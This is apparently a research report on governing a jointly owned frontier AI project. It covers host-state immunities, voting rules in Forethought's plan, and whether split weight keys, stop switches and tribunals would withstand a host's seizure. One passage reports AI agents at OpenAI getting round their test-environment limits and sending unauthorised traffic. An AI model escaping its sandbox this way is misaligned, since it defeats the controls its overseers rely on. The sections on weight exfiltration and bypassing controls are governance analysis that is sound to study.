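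If one side failed to present its arguments, the tribunal could still rule for the other after checking the facts and the law. It could also indicate temporary measures to protect each side's rights before it ruled, though the word "indicate" made it doubtful that a party had to follow them. A ruling that the board or another organ had exceeded its powers bound every member. This gave a minority some protection if a large member won a vote on something outside the organ's powers.

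Intelsat's contract with Comsat had a separate arbitration clause, which sent disputes to the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris. The other members could therefore take Comsat to a tribunal outside the United States.

No member seems to have used either body's treaty arbitration against a host, so any test of such clauses has to come from elsewhere.

### The Palestinian mission to the United Nations

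In 1947 the United States signed a headquarters agreement with the United Nations. The United States promised not to obstruct people whom the UN invited to New York on official business, and to submit disputes to three arbitrators. In 1974 the UN invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to attend as an observer, and the PLO opened an office in the city.

In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which banned the PLO from having an office in the United States. The State Department had warned that closing the mission would violate the headquarters agreement, but President Reagan signed the Act as part of a larger law that funded the State Department. The ban was due to take effect on 21 March 1988.

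The UN Secretary-General demanded arbitration in January and named his arbitrator in February. The United States did not name one, and the tribunal never met. Under the headquarters agreement, the president of the ICJ could choose the third arbitrator if the first two could not agree on one, but nobody could name an arbitrator for a party that failed to do so.

The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. The court answered 55 days later, in *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), with a unanimous opinion that the United States did. The US government had already told the UN that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose", because it was taking the PLO to an American court and would leave the PLO's office open until that court ruled.

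Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled in New York on 29 June. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) reproduces his decision. He refused to order arbitration because he thought only the President and Congress could decide whether the United States would submit to an international tribunal. But he also refused to close the mission. American courts try to read a statute so that it does not conflict with an earlier treaty, and Congress had not clearly said it meant to override this one. The Act applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary" but did not mention treaties, although another part of the same law did. The government announced in August that it would not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

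This is close to the strongest kind of evidence that a promise can restrain a host. Congress wanted the office closed and the Attorney General tried to close it, but they lost because of the headquarters agreement, and the government complied. The arbitration clause achieved little by comparison, and the American judge did not defer to the ICJ's opinion.

Three things limit how much the result shows. The government was divided, and the State Department may have been glad to lose. A small office was worth far less to the United States than a frontier AI model would be. Judge Palmieri also accepted that Congress could override the treaty if it said so plainly. Congress had done this before. In 1884 the Supreme Court read a law on Chinese immigration narrowly to keep it consistent with a treaty, but four years later Congress amended the law and the courts applied the new version.

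The protection a treaty gives in a national court depends on the country. German courts generally treat a treaty as equal in rank to an ordinary federal law, so a later law can override it. The Dutch constitution requires courts to disregard a statute that conflicts with certain kinds of treaty provision, even if the statute is newer. Founders who expect to rely on a host country's courts should check how those courts rank treaties before choosing a site.

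### Visas for the General Assembly

The headquarters agreement also requires the United States to let delegates reach the UN, whatever its relations with their governments, and to grant visas "as promptly as possible", as The Indian Express' *Can US deny visas to foreign officials attending UN General Assembly?* (2026) explains. The US government claims that it may still refuse visas on grounds of security, terrorism and foreign policy. When Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it added a reservation about American security and control of immigration. In November 1988, a few months after losing its case against the mission, the government refused a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat. The UN's lawyers denied that the reservation allowed the United States to keep out invited speakers.

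In August 2025 the US State Department denied or revoked visas for Palestinian officials before the UN General Assembly, and the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, spoke by video. The department refused him a visa again in September 2026. *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation to attend the UN* (Lee, 2026) reports that the department accused the Palestinian Authority of pursuing cases against Israel in international courts and paying the families of prisoners. Palestinian diplomats already accredited to the UN could still attend.

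The other members worked around the refusals. In December 1988 the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that Arafat could speak. Yeni Şafak's *Hamas* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Assembly voted 152 to 3, with four abstentions, to show a recorded speech by Abbas in the hall. This worked because a speech is easy to move or transmit. The members of a joint AI project could not so easily replace an inspector whom the host had refused to admit.

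The visa refusals are evidence against relying on host-state promises. The same agreement that had kept the PLO's office open did not get Arafat or Abbas into the United States, although no public record suggests that either was a physical danger to the country. A host is likely to act on its own interpretation of a security exception, and the visa dispute never reached arbitrators. EUMETSAT's stricter wording and outside appointing authority would make a ruling easier to get, but German border police would still decide who could enter when they arrived.

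### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. The Netherlands and other members have promised it immunities, but the United States, which is not a member, has not.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the ICC's officials, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of the year his government had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. The sanctions froze any property they had in the United States and barred Americans and American companies from providing them services. Banks in other countries often comply with such sanctions because they need dollars and American customers.

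The effects reached the ICC's ordinary suppliers. In May 2025 the press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the ICC as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the court, said that he had lost his accounts with American companies and that a travel site had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. In autumn 2025 the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

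The Dutch government does not seem to have broken any promise, but its promises did not help. The United States did not need access to the building because it could put pressure on companies that the ICC relied on. Still, it did not gain control of the court, and the judges had not withdrawn the warrant by the end of 2025. Lee writes that the US government has since begun a campaign to dismantle the ICC, which suggests that the sanctions did not make the judges comply.

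A joint AI project without the United States would be vulnerable in the same way, and probably more so, because it would need American chips and software far more than a criminal court does. If the United States joined, its partners could at least ask it to promise in the treaty not to sanction the project or its staff. An American president could break that promise, but the project would then have grounds to challenge the sanctions in court.

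### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Legal remedies may also arrive too late or give a member something other than what it wanted. Eurodif was a joint company that enriched uranium for power stations at a plant in France. Its partners in the mid-1970s were France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that Eurodif, unlike Urenco, operated under French law alone, and that only France had access to the enrichment technology.

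In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to help build the plant, and in return Iran could buy a tenth of the enriched uranium. Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, and therefore 10 per cent of Eurodif. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

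After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government abandoned the nuclear programme and stopped buying enriched uranium. It then asked for its loan back. French companies wanted compensation for the contracts Iran had cancelled, and some asked French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran, according to *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*. Framatome, which built reactors, had won an arbitration award in July 1985. MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reports that, in another arbitration over a cancelled power station, a tribunal in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies about $716 million. The French side had a practical advantage throughout, because the plant, Iran's money and the courts that could freeze it were all in France.

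By 1991 Iran wanted uranium again. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French newspapers reporting that the French and Iranian foreign ministers had been about to sign a settlement in July when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal. France refused, arguing that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and the newspapers pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station.

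The two governments settled at the end of the year. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest and kept its indirect stake in Eurodif, but it never received any fuel.

After inflation, Iran probably got back less than it had lent. American consumer prices were about 2.8 times as high in 1991 as in 1974, so $1.6 billion in 1991 bought roughly what $580 million had bought when the Shah made the loan. France had paid some of the money in instalments during the 1980s, so the real loss was smaller than this comparison suggests.

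Iran cancelled first, and France had good reasons not to give it uranium in 1991, so this was not a simple case of a host breaking its word. It still shows that a member can recover its money and remain a shareholder without getting any of the product. Arbitrators can value a loan or a cancelled order. They could also order a host to deliver uranium or reopen a data centre, but they could not force it to comply.

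The remedy a member needs depends on why it joined. A member that joined as an investor may be content with compensation, but one that joined to avoid depending on another country's AI would find compensation a poor substitute, particularly if it came twelve years later. The Iranian government drew a similar conclusion and has cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

### What immunities do well

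Defenders of immunities can reply that shared bodies rarely face armed seizure. They are much more likely to face a tax demand, a lawsuit from a disappointed contractor or a local judge's order to hand over files. Immunities work well against these because tax offices and judges usually follow the law.

Exempting a jointly owned body from its host's taxes protects the other members. Germany, which hosts EUMETSAT, pays about a fifth of its contributions. If Germany could tax EUMETSAT, the other members would provide about 80 cents of every euro it collected. A host would always be tempted to raise the rate, and the exemption removes that temptation without anyone having to vote.

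Defenders also argue that a clear promise makes seizure politically harder. The 1988 dispute supports them to some extent. Before Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, the State Department used the headquarters agreement to argue against it, and the judge later relied on the agreement to keep the office open. Without a written promise, the officials who opposed closure would have had a weaker argument and the judge might have had no rule to apply. However, the United States was willing to accept a vote of 152 to 3 over a visa.

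EUMETSAT's record doesn't settle the question. Germany is not known to have tried to take over the satellites or search the archives, but it had little to gain by doing so and would have lost the trust of every partner. It would probably have acted much the same without the protocol. The more convincing case for immunities is that they prevent small encroachments, which would otherwise be likely and which few people would hear about.

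American courts have narrowed even this ordinary protection. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, farmers and fishermen from the Indian state of Gujarat sued the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, which is based in Washington. The lender had put $450 million into a coal-fired power station that they said had damaged their land and water. A 1945 law gives international organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments, and the lender argued that this meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945. In February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to one, that it meant the immunity governments have today. Since 1976, people have been able to sue foreign governments in American courts over some commercial activities.

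The farmers and fishermen still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India. A consortium that sold AI services from the United States would have less chance of avoiding a lawsuit on that ground. The Supreme Court noted that founders can write a wider immunity into an organisation's own charter, and a joint AI project hosted in the United States would need to do so. The 1945 law also lets the President withdraw or limit the immunities it grants, so the host government alone could remove the protection of a consortium that relied on it.

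## Voting and ownership plans for a joint AI project

The founders of a joint AI project would have to agree on who can pass a decision and who can block one. They could borrow rules from Intelsat, EUMETSAT or Airbus. So far, governments have talked much more about supervising frontier AI than about owning it together.

### What governments have started

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and check compliance. This body would regulate models without owning any. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

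The Paris call followed in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence". But the commitments cover testing, early warnings and technical standards, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding.

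Some governments are also paying for AI development. Global News reports that Canada is investing $1.6 billion in the Canadian company Cohere, but that is a national stake. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

Of these initiatives, the European Future AI Initiative is the closest to a consortium. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The states are preparing a public consortium that will hold shares in a non-profit laboratory. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

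The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. Its resources are small by frontier standards. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of leading AI chips.

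### Who would own Forethought's project

The most detailed plan for a jointly owned frontier project is the one Forethought published in January 2026. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Its nine founders, the countries that would also share the key to the model weights, would divide the equity like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
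|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained a very large model without permission. These countries would share half of the 10 per cent equally and half by population, so India would get about one percentage point. A country can be in good standing without being a member, and it is unclear whether such a country would vote. Forethought says that votes follow equity, which suggests that it would, but also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

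Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. If countries in good standing got their ten points free and everyone else paid the same price per point, the United States would pay about $578 billion of the $1 trillion, the other founders $167 billion and the buyers $256 billion. These sums are very uncertain, because Belfield expects a run to cost much less, between $10 billion and $100 billion, within a decade.

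A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The other eight founders would share 15 percentage points, an average of less than two each. If they divided these in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand, a founder, would have about 0.2 points and no seat.

### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and the plan lists the major ones that would need two-thirds. The right-hand column below gives examples of decisions not on the list.

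| Major decisions | Probably ordinary decisions |
|---|---|
| Choosing the company that develops the AI | Budgets and research plans |
| Constraints on the AI's "constitution", which describes how it should behave | Starting a training run and choosing its size |
| Deploying a model, or releasing its weights | Prices for using the models |
| Passing intellectual property to a private company | When to sell more equity |
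| Excluding a would-be member, or judging a country's standing | Letting a member train a large model outside the project |
| Amending or enforcing the treaty | Choosing sites for new data centres |

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could decide everything in the right-hand column alone. The other members together would have at most 48 per cent, so their votes could not change the outcome.

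Some of these ordinary decisions could matter a lot. Members would need the project's permission for any outside training run above 10²⁷ operations, so the United States could approve its own companies' runs and refuse Germany's. Germany might reply that such permissions are part of enforcing the treaty, which is a major decision. It is also unclear whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. If it doesn't, the United States could use a new model for AI research without anyone else's agreement.

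The United States could also block every major decision, since it has more than a third of the votes. Forethought wants constraints that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country. If members voted on those constraints after the project had begun, the United States could block them. The founders could avoid this by writing the constraints into the treaty, so that blocking votes could prevent their removal.

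### When 52 per cent becomes two-thirds

Companies may buy equity but may not vote. Whether the United States can pass major decisions alone depends on how this non-voting equity is counted.

If only *v* of the 100 points of equity count towards the total, the American share is 52/*v*, which is at least two-thirds when *v* is 78 or less. The United States could therefore pass a major decision alone if 22 or more points dropped out of the count, as would happen if the 23 points for sale were excluded.

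Companies would not even have to buy them. The project would sell this equity in stages, and at the start nobody would own it.

| Points that count | Total | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All equity, whoever holds it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the countries in good standing, with every point for sale sold to countries | 90 | 57.8% |
| Founders and countries in good standing only | 77 | 67.5% |
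| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

On the first day, the United States could therefore have between two-thirds and almost four-fifths of the votes that count. If countries in good standing vote, other countries would bring the US share back below two-thirds by buying just over one of the 23 points. If countries in good standing don't vote, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points.

The United States could influence how quickly that happened. The timing of equity sales is not on the list of major decisions, so an American majority could delay them or offer the equity to companies first. Excluding a would-be member requires two-thirds of the votes, but the United States would hold that share while few countries had bought in. It could also use those votes to amend the treaty.

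If all 100 points are counted instead, a major decision needs 66.7 points, and the United States must get 14.7 of those from other members. If only the founders can vote at first, they have 67 points between them, a third of a point more than they need. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision alone. The allies' 15 per cent could therefore give them no power over major decisions or give almost every one of them a veto, depending on which points are counted.

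Forethought says the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, which is true only if all the equity is counted, including unissued and non-voting shares. Companies normally leave those shares out when they count votes, and a lawyer reading the draft treaty might well do the same. As with EUMETSAT's 30 per cent cap, one more sentence would remove the ambiguity.

### The clause about founders

In the main text of the plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. That is six of the nine founders, as with the split key, so the United States would need five other founders to agree, no matter how much equity had been sold or who had bought it.

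The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second requirement and says only that major decisions need two-thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, since the draft is meant to set out the same proposal, but it may remove the whole protection. Without the requirement, the allies' power over major decisions depends on how the members count equity and how fast they sell it, and the United States could control the pace of sales.

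The founders would also have to protect the clause from amendment. If two-thirds of the vote share were enough to amend the treaty, the United States could delete the clause as soon as the project began. Amendments should therefore also require the approval of six founders, as they would under the main text.

Even with the clause, all eight allies together could not replace the company that develops the AI or order a pause in training. They could refuse to deploy a dangerous model, but they could not make the United States stop building it.

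### Letting the others decide without the leader

Under Intelsat's permanent rules, a decision passes with the support of either four governors who hold two-thirds of the weighted vote or all but three of the governors. The second option allows a decision to pass without the largest member. The table below applies these rules to a board with one governor from each of the nine founders.

| Rule for major decisions | To pass one, the United States needs | To pass one without it | To block one, the United States needs |
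|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, counting only founders' equity | Nobody | Impossible | Nobody |
| The same, with the clause about founders | Five others | Impossible | Nobody |
| Intelsat's rules without its 40% cap | Three others | Six of the other eight | Three others |
| Intelsat's rules with its 40% cap | Four others, if they have equal votes | Six of the other eight | Three others |

Intelsat's rules would make it slightly easier for the United States to pass a major decision than the clause about founders would, but they would end its sole veto, which the clause keeps. The United States would probably care much more about losing the veto, because without it, six governments that had paid a small part of the cost could stop or redirect a project the United States had mostly paid for.

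The effect of an "all but three" rule depends on the size of the board. The rule requires six governors out of nine, but 17 out of 20. As more countries bought seats, the United States could recruit three partners more easily, while the others would still need nearly everyone else to agree, which would be harder on a larger board. On a board of seven, four governors would be enough to decide anything. A fixed fraction, such as two-thirds of the board, would avoid both extremes.

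A compromise would be to use this second way of passing decisions only to halt or delay work. Six of the other founders could order a pause in training or delay a deployment, but they could not deploy a model over American objections. The United States would then risk losing time but not control of how the project used its models. It might still reject this compromise if it thought a rival was close behind.

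### Interim terms when the leader expects to gain

Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's first agreement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the project developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached that point.

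According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, everyone in 1964 expected the American technical lead to shrink, so both sides could gain from settling the permanent terms later. An AI leader might instead expect its lead to grow, because if AI systems speed up AI research, whoever has the best model may improve it fastest. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may then be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. A promise to hold new talks would also be worth less to the allies. Suppose the United States could demand 60 per cent of the votes today and expected to be able to demand 80 per cent in ten years. It could readily promise to renegotiate then, because the talks would favour it.

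The proposed date makes this worse for the allies. If the project developed AGI in 2031, the founders could put off negotiating the permanent terms until 2036. By then, the United States would have spent five years directing the ordinary use of a system that could do almost any job.

The allies' bargaining power may also peak early. Forethought notes that the United States might no longer depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would do better to get their protections at the start, or to supply chips and machines in stages and only while the United States kept to the rules. The first treaty could also cut the American share of the votes automatically on fixed dates, so the allies would not have to negotiate the cuts later with a stronger partner. The United States would see this too, and might ask for something in return.

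### Three other ways to divide control

Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading AI companies. He considers three ways of voting:

- Every participating state must agree, which would give all of them a veto.
- Each state has one vote and a simple majority decides.
- Each state has some basic votes and gets more for its contributions, as at the IMF and the World Bank.

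Forethought's plan has nine founders, so any five could outvote the United States under the second option. Under the third, the result depends on the mix of equal and equity-based votes. If half the votes were divided equally and half followed the founders' equity, the United States would have about 44 per cent and need at least one partner for a simple majority.

Belfield thinks the United States would reject all three, because each risks either deadlock or an American defeat. He expects the American government to make the decisions and to inform or consult the other members, who would have no formal right to decide. They could still negotiate terms before joining, object during the project and leave. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and get limited access to an aircraft whose development the United States leads.

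This partnership would give the allies fewer rights than Forethought's plan, though perhaps not much less influence. A government that supplies essential machines and can leave may get more attention than one with two per cent of the votes. But leaving is a crude way to object, and it works best for a country whose contribution the project still needs. Canada, for example, might have much less influence than the Netherlands.

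*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing control equally between two rivals, the United States and China. Its draft agreement would halt dangerous AI development rather than set up a joint project. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council. Both would have to agree before the council took any new step, and either could veto a decision by the agreement's technical body. Other countries could join the council later.

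The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ could start only if an American and a Chinese inspector at the site both approved it in writing. Blocking runs when the inspectors disagree suits an agreement meant to stop AI development, but it would severely hinder a joint project to build AI.

The vetoes could also work against caution. In an urgent case, the technical body's head could lower the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years and one member refused to lower the limit, a permitted run could achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing. The draft's restrictions on research into better methods should slow this, but a veto over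 tightening the rules could still gradually weaken them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AI development to one or more private companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares. He calls this open global investment. The host government would regulate the companies and could forbid a product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise them. Foreign governments could vote their shares, regulate sales in their own countries and use diplomacy. As a last resort, they might seize any data centres on their territory.

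Control would depend on how many votes each share carries, as well as how many shares each member owns. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that some shares might carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. He also mentions a limit of perhaps 20 per cent on any one foreign country's stake. If a company had 999 shares with one vote each and a single share with a thousand votes, the owner of that single share would have 50.03 per cent of the votes with 0.1 per cent of the shares. A limit on ownership would not prevent this unless it also applied to votes.

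| Plan | Who can decide alone | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, ordinary decisions | United States | United States |
| Forethought, major decisions with the clause about founders | Nobody | United States |
| Belfield's expected arrangement | United States | United States |
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody; the United States and China must agree | United States or China |
| Bostrom's shareholding model | Whoever has most of the votes, within the host's laws | The host government |

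If the company were American, the United States could block decisions in all five rows. Only in Bostrom's model could foreign investors in principle outvote American ones on ordinary business, and even then the United States, as host, could stop them without using votes.

### The price of American entry

Forethought defends the American majority mainly by arguing that it is feasible. The United States already leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is one that it dominates anyway, through private companies or with government backing. A majority would also let the project make decisions quickly. On this view, a plan that gave the allies more power would be better, but it would never be carried out.

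If the United States shared control of major decisions, other countries would pay part of the cost, and foreign researchers might be more willing to help. The project would also get priority access to the most advanced chips. If these benefits weren't enough to persuade the United States, the allies could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines, close their markets or build a rival project. MacAskill argues that such threats need not be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

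That last argument also supports the main objection to the plan. If the United States gives up very little, the allies may be buying influence without protection. On the figures above, the eight allies would pay $167 billion towards a trillion-dollar training run and stop training frontier models of their own, but they would have no power beyond persuasion over ordinary decisions. An ally that left and trained a large model without permission could lose its good standing and be cut off from trade in AI. Under one way of counting the equity, the United States could make that judgement alone.

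Forethought replies that if the allies stayed out, they would have even less say over AGI and could end up with no power at all. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect deal, but it assumes that the United States could do nearly as well without them. Belfield is less sure. He thinks the allies could combine European and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers, and that withholding these would at least slow an American project relative to China's. He admits that the threat is weaker because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

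The clause about founders seems the most realistic demand for the allies to make. It would leave the United States in charge of daily business and let it veto any decision, so the United States would give up much less than under Intelsat's second way of passing decisions. The allies could then try to add a few items to the list of major decisions, starting with equity sales, very large training runs and the use of new models inside the project. The United States accepted a similar limit in Intelsat's 12.5-vote rule, though it needed other countries' goodwill more then.

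The American government has shown little sign yet that it would accept such a limit for AI. It did not sign the September statement or the Paris call, although neither would have given other countries a vote over American companies. This is only weak evidence, because signing would have brought it no money, chips or researchers.

Forethought recommends that the allies form a coalition before they approach the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Four of the eight allies, Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, signed the September statement, but Britain and Japan did not. The allies would have to agree on what to ask for while the United States still needed their chips and machines.

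## Would the devices hold if the host tried to take over an AI project?

Suppose the allies negotiate well, so that major decisions need approval from six of the nine founders, the key to the model weights is split into nine parts, any three founders can stop the machines, and a tribunal can hear disputes. Some years later, the host decides it wants the project for itself. Under Forethought's plan, the host would be the United States, and half the computing capacity would be on its territory.

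The argument that the other members would be safe rests on five claims:

1. The host needs something that the others hold.
2. It cannot copy the weights without anyone noticing.
3. The others would learn of a seizure in time to respond.
4. They could then stop the machines in the host country, or run the model on their own.
5. The host expects to lose more than it would gain.

A host that believed all five claims would not try to take over the project. But the claims depend on one another. If the host can copy the weights in secret, the other members will not know to respond, and switching off the host's machines months later will not remove the copy.

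### What the host needs from the others

The host would still need new chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a project costing $10 billion this year would cost between $40 billion and about $120 billion in two years. A host that had lost access to Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips would struggle to keep up, however many computers it had seized.

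But a takeover might not have to last long. Chips already installed keep working for years, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The United States is one of them, so it could add its own companies' machines to those it seized. Suppliers that refused to sell would also lose some of their best customers. The host would depend heavily on the others to lead for ten years, but much less if it thinks one year with the model would be enough.

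### Noticing a raid or a theft

An open seizure would be hard to hide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter by the next day. If officials entered a joint project's data centres, foreign staff and customers would probably know within hours.

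A secret copy is much harder to notice. The project can limit how fast data leaves a building and log every transfer, which would catch a careless thief. But the host's own engineers may run the building, and they could carry the copy out on a few disks.

Detection can be slow even without a hostile government. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that had got round the limits of their test environments. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the engineers understood the traffic's wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, so foreign inspectors in a building that someone else ran would probably need longer.

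The other members can therefore expect to learn of a raid, but not necessarily of a theft of the model's weights. Chips that never release the weights in readable form would make theft harder, if they could withstand tampering in a government laboratory.

### Stopping the machines or running the model elsewhere

The best support for the fourth claim is that the other eight founders hold eight parts of the key, two more than they need, and half the computers. They could refuse to renew the host's permission to run the machines, and they could open their own copies of the model.

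Much of the equipment for this does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to make certain training steps depend on several governments' approval, and notes that nobody has implemented a detailed design. Until that happens, a stop switch is a software command or a circuit breaker in a building that the host's police can surround.

Whether the other members can run the model themselves depends on how the project delivers it. Belfield describes two options for an American-led project. Users in every member country could reach the model through one central service, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. The host can cut members off from a central service by closing their accounts. If the weights are held locally, members with enough computers can keep running the model, but the weights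 can be stolen from more places.

A compromise would be to store encrypted copies abroad and open them only if the host broke the treaty. The founders would have to practise opening and starting these copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", and the same is true of a backup nobody has ever started.

### The first hour, week and year

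Suppose the project has 100 units of computing capacity, 50 in the host country and 10 in each of five others. A finished model is serving customers, and the machines need fresh permission every day to run. One Friday evening, officials and police enter all the data centres in the host country. The table shows how the other members could use each device, with assumptions in italics.

| Device | First hour | First week | First year |
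|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | No use until the council meets | Suspend the host, *if its own vote doesn't count* | Replace the developer and set terms for the host's return |
| Split key | Keep stored files closed, but not the weights in use | Open their own copies, *if they have stored some abroad* | Protect new models, but not the one the host has copied |
| Stop switch | Stop the seized machines, *if three founders act and the switch works* | Keep them stopped, *if the host can't bypass the chips' checks* | Little use once the host has other chips |
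| Foreign sites | Keep running, *if they can block commands from the host* | Serve customers with 50 units, *if all five countries cooperate* | Expand, *if chip suppliers favour them* |
| Tribunal | No use | File a request | Win damages or an order to withdraw, *which the host may ignore* |

The first hour matters most because copying is quick. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second can carry a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. To stop the machines in time, the other members would have to hear of the raid, reach three leaders and get them to act within half an hour on a Friday evening. Permissions renewed daily would be too slow, because the current one might have most of a day left. If the readable weights never left the chips, the officials would first have to break the chips' protections, which might take months.

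Whether the devices hold in the first week depends on details of the treaty. Under Forethought's plan, enforcing the agreement is a major decision, so the United States could veto any measure against itself. EUMETSAT's members can exclude a state without counting its vote, and an AI treaty would need the same rule.

The key could fail in a similar way. If the founders had given the United States an essential half of it to win American agreement, the other eight could not open their copies, and they would have 50 units of computers with no model to run on them. A veto over *unlocking* is therefore especially dangerous if the host holds it.

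If everything works except the protection inside the chips, there are two separate projects by the end of the week. The host has a readable copy of the model and whatever machines it can get running. The other members have the same model and 50 units spread over five countries. They can continue without depending on the host, but they have failed to keep the model from it.

The tribunal would come too late to change this, because forming one could take a hundred days even on Intelsat's quick timetable. An award might still matter in the second half of the year, because it would give governments and companies a legal reason to refuse to deal with the host.

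### What the host would have gained

The host would gain a copy of the weights, some computers and perhaps some staff, and each would stay useful for a different length of time.

#### The copy

If the other founders can open their own copies of the model, the host's copy gives it no lead over them. It still frees the host from the project's rules and gives it a lead over countries that don't have the model, and over any founders that have no copy or can't unlock theirs.

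The evidence from 2026 on how quickly rivals could erase that lead is thin. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July whose weights were to be public. The evaluators had it attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times.

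These figures measure a gap in ability, but an earlier British report allows a rough estimate of the gap in time. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models completed just over half of a simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were about equally hard, Kimi K3 could do in July what the best public models could do in March, which puts it four months behind or a little more.

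The gap looks longer on other tasks. In a test built on 41 flaws in web-browser software, the best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't reflect what ordinary users could do, but it is suitable here because a government with the weights could remove the safeguards too. All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks, so four months is a guess about that kind of work only.

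#### When automated research would make the lead matter more

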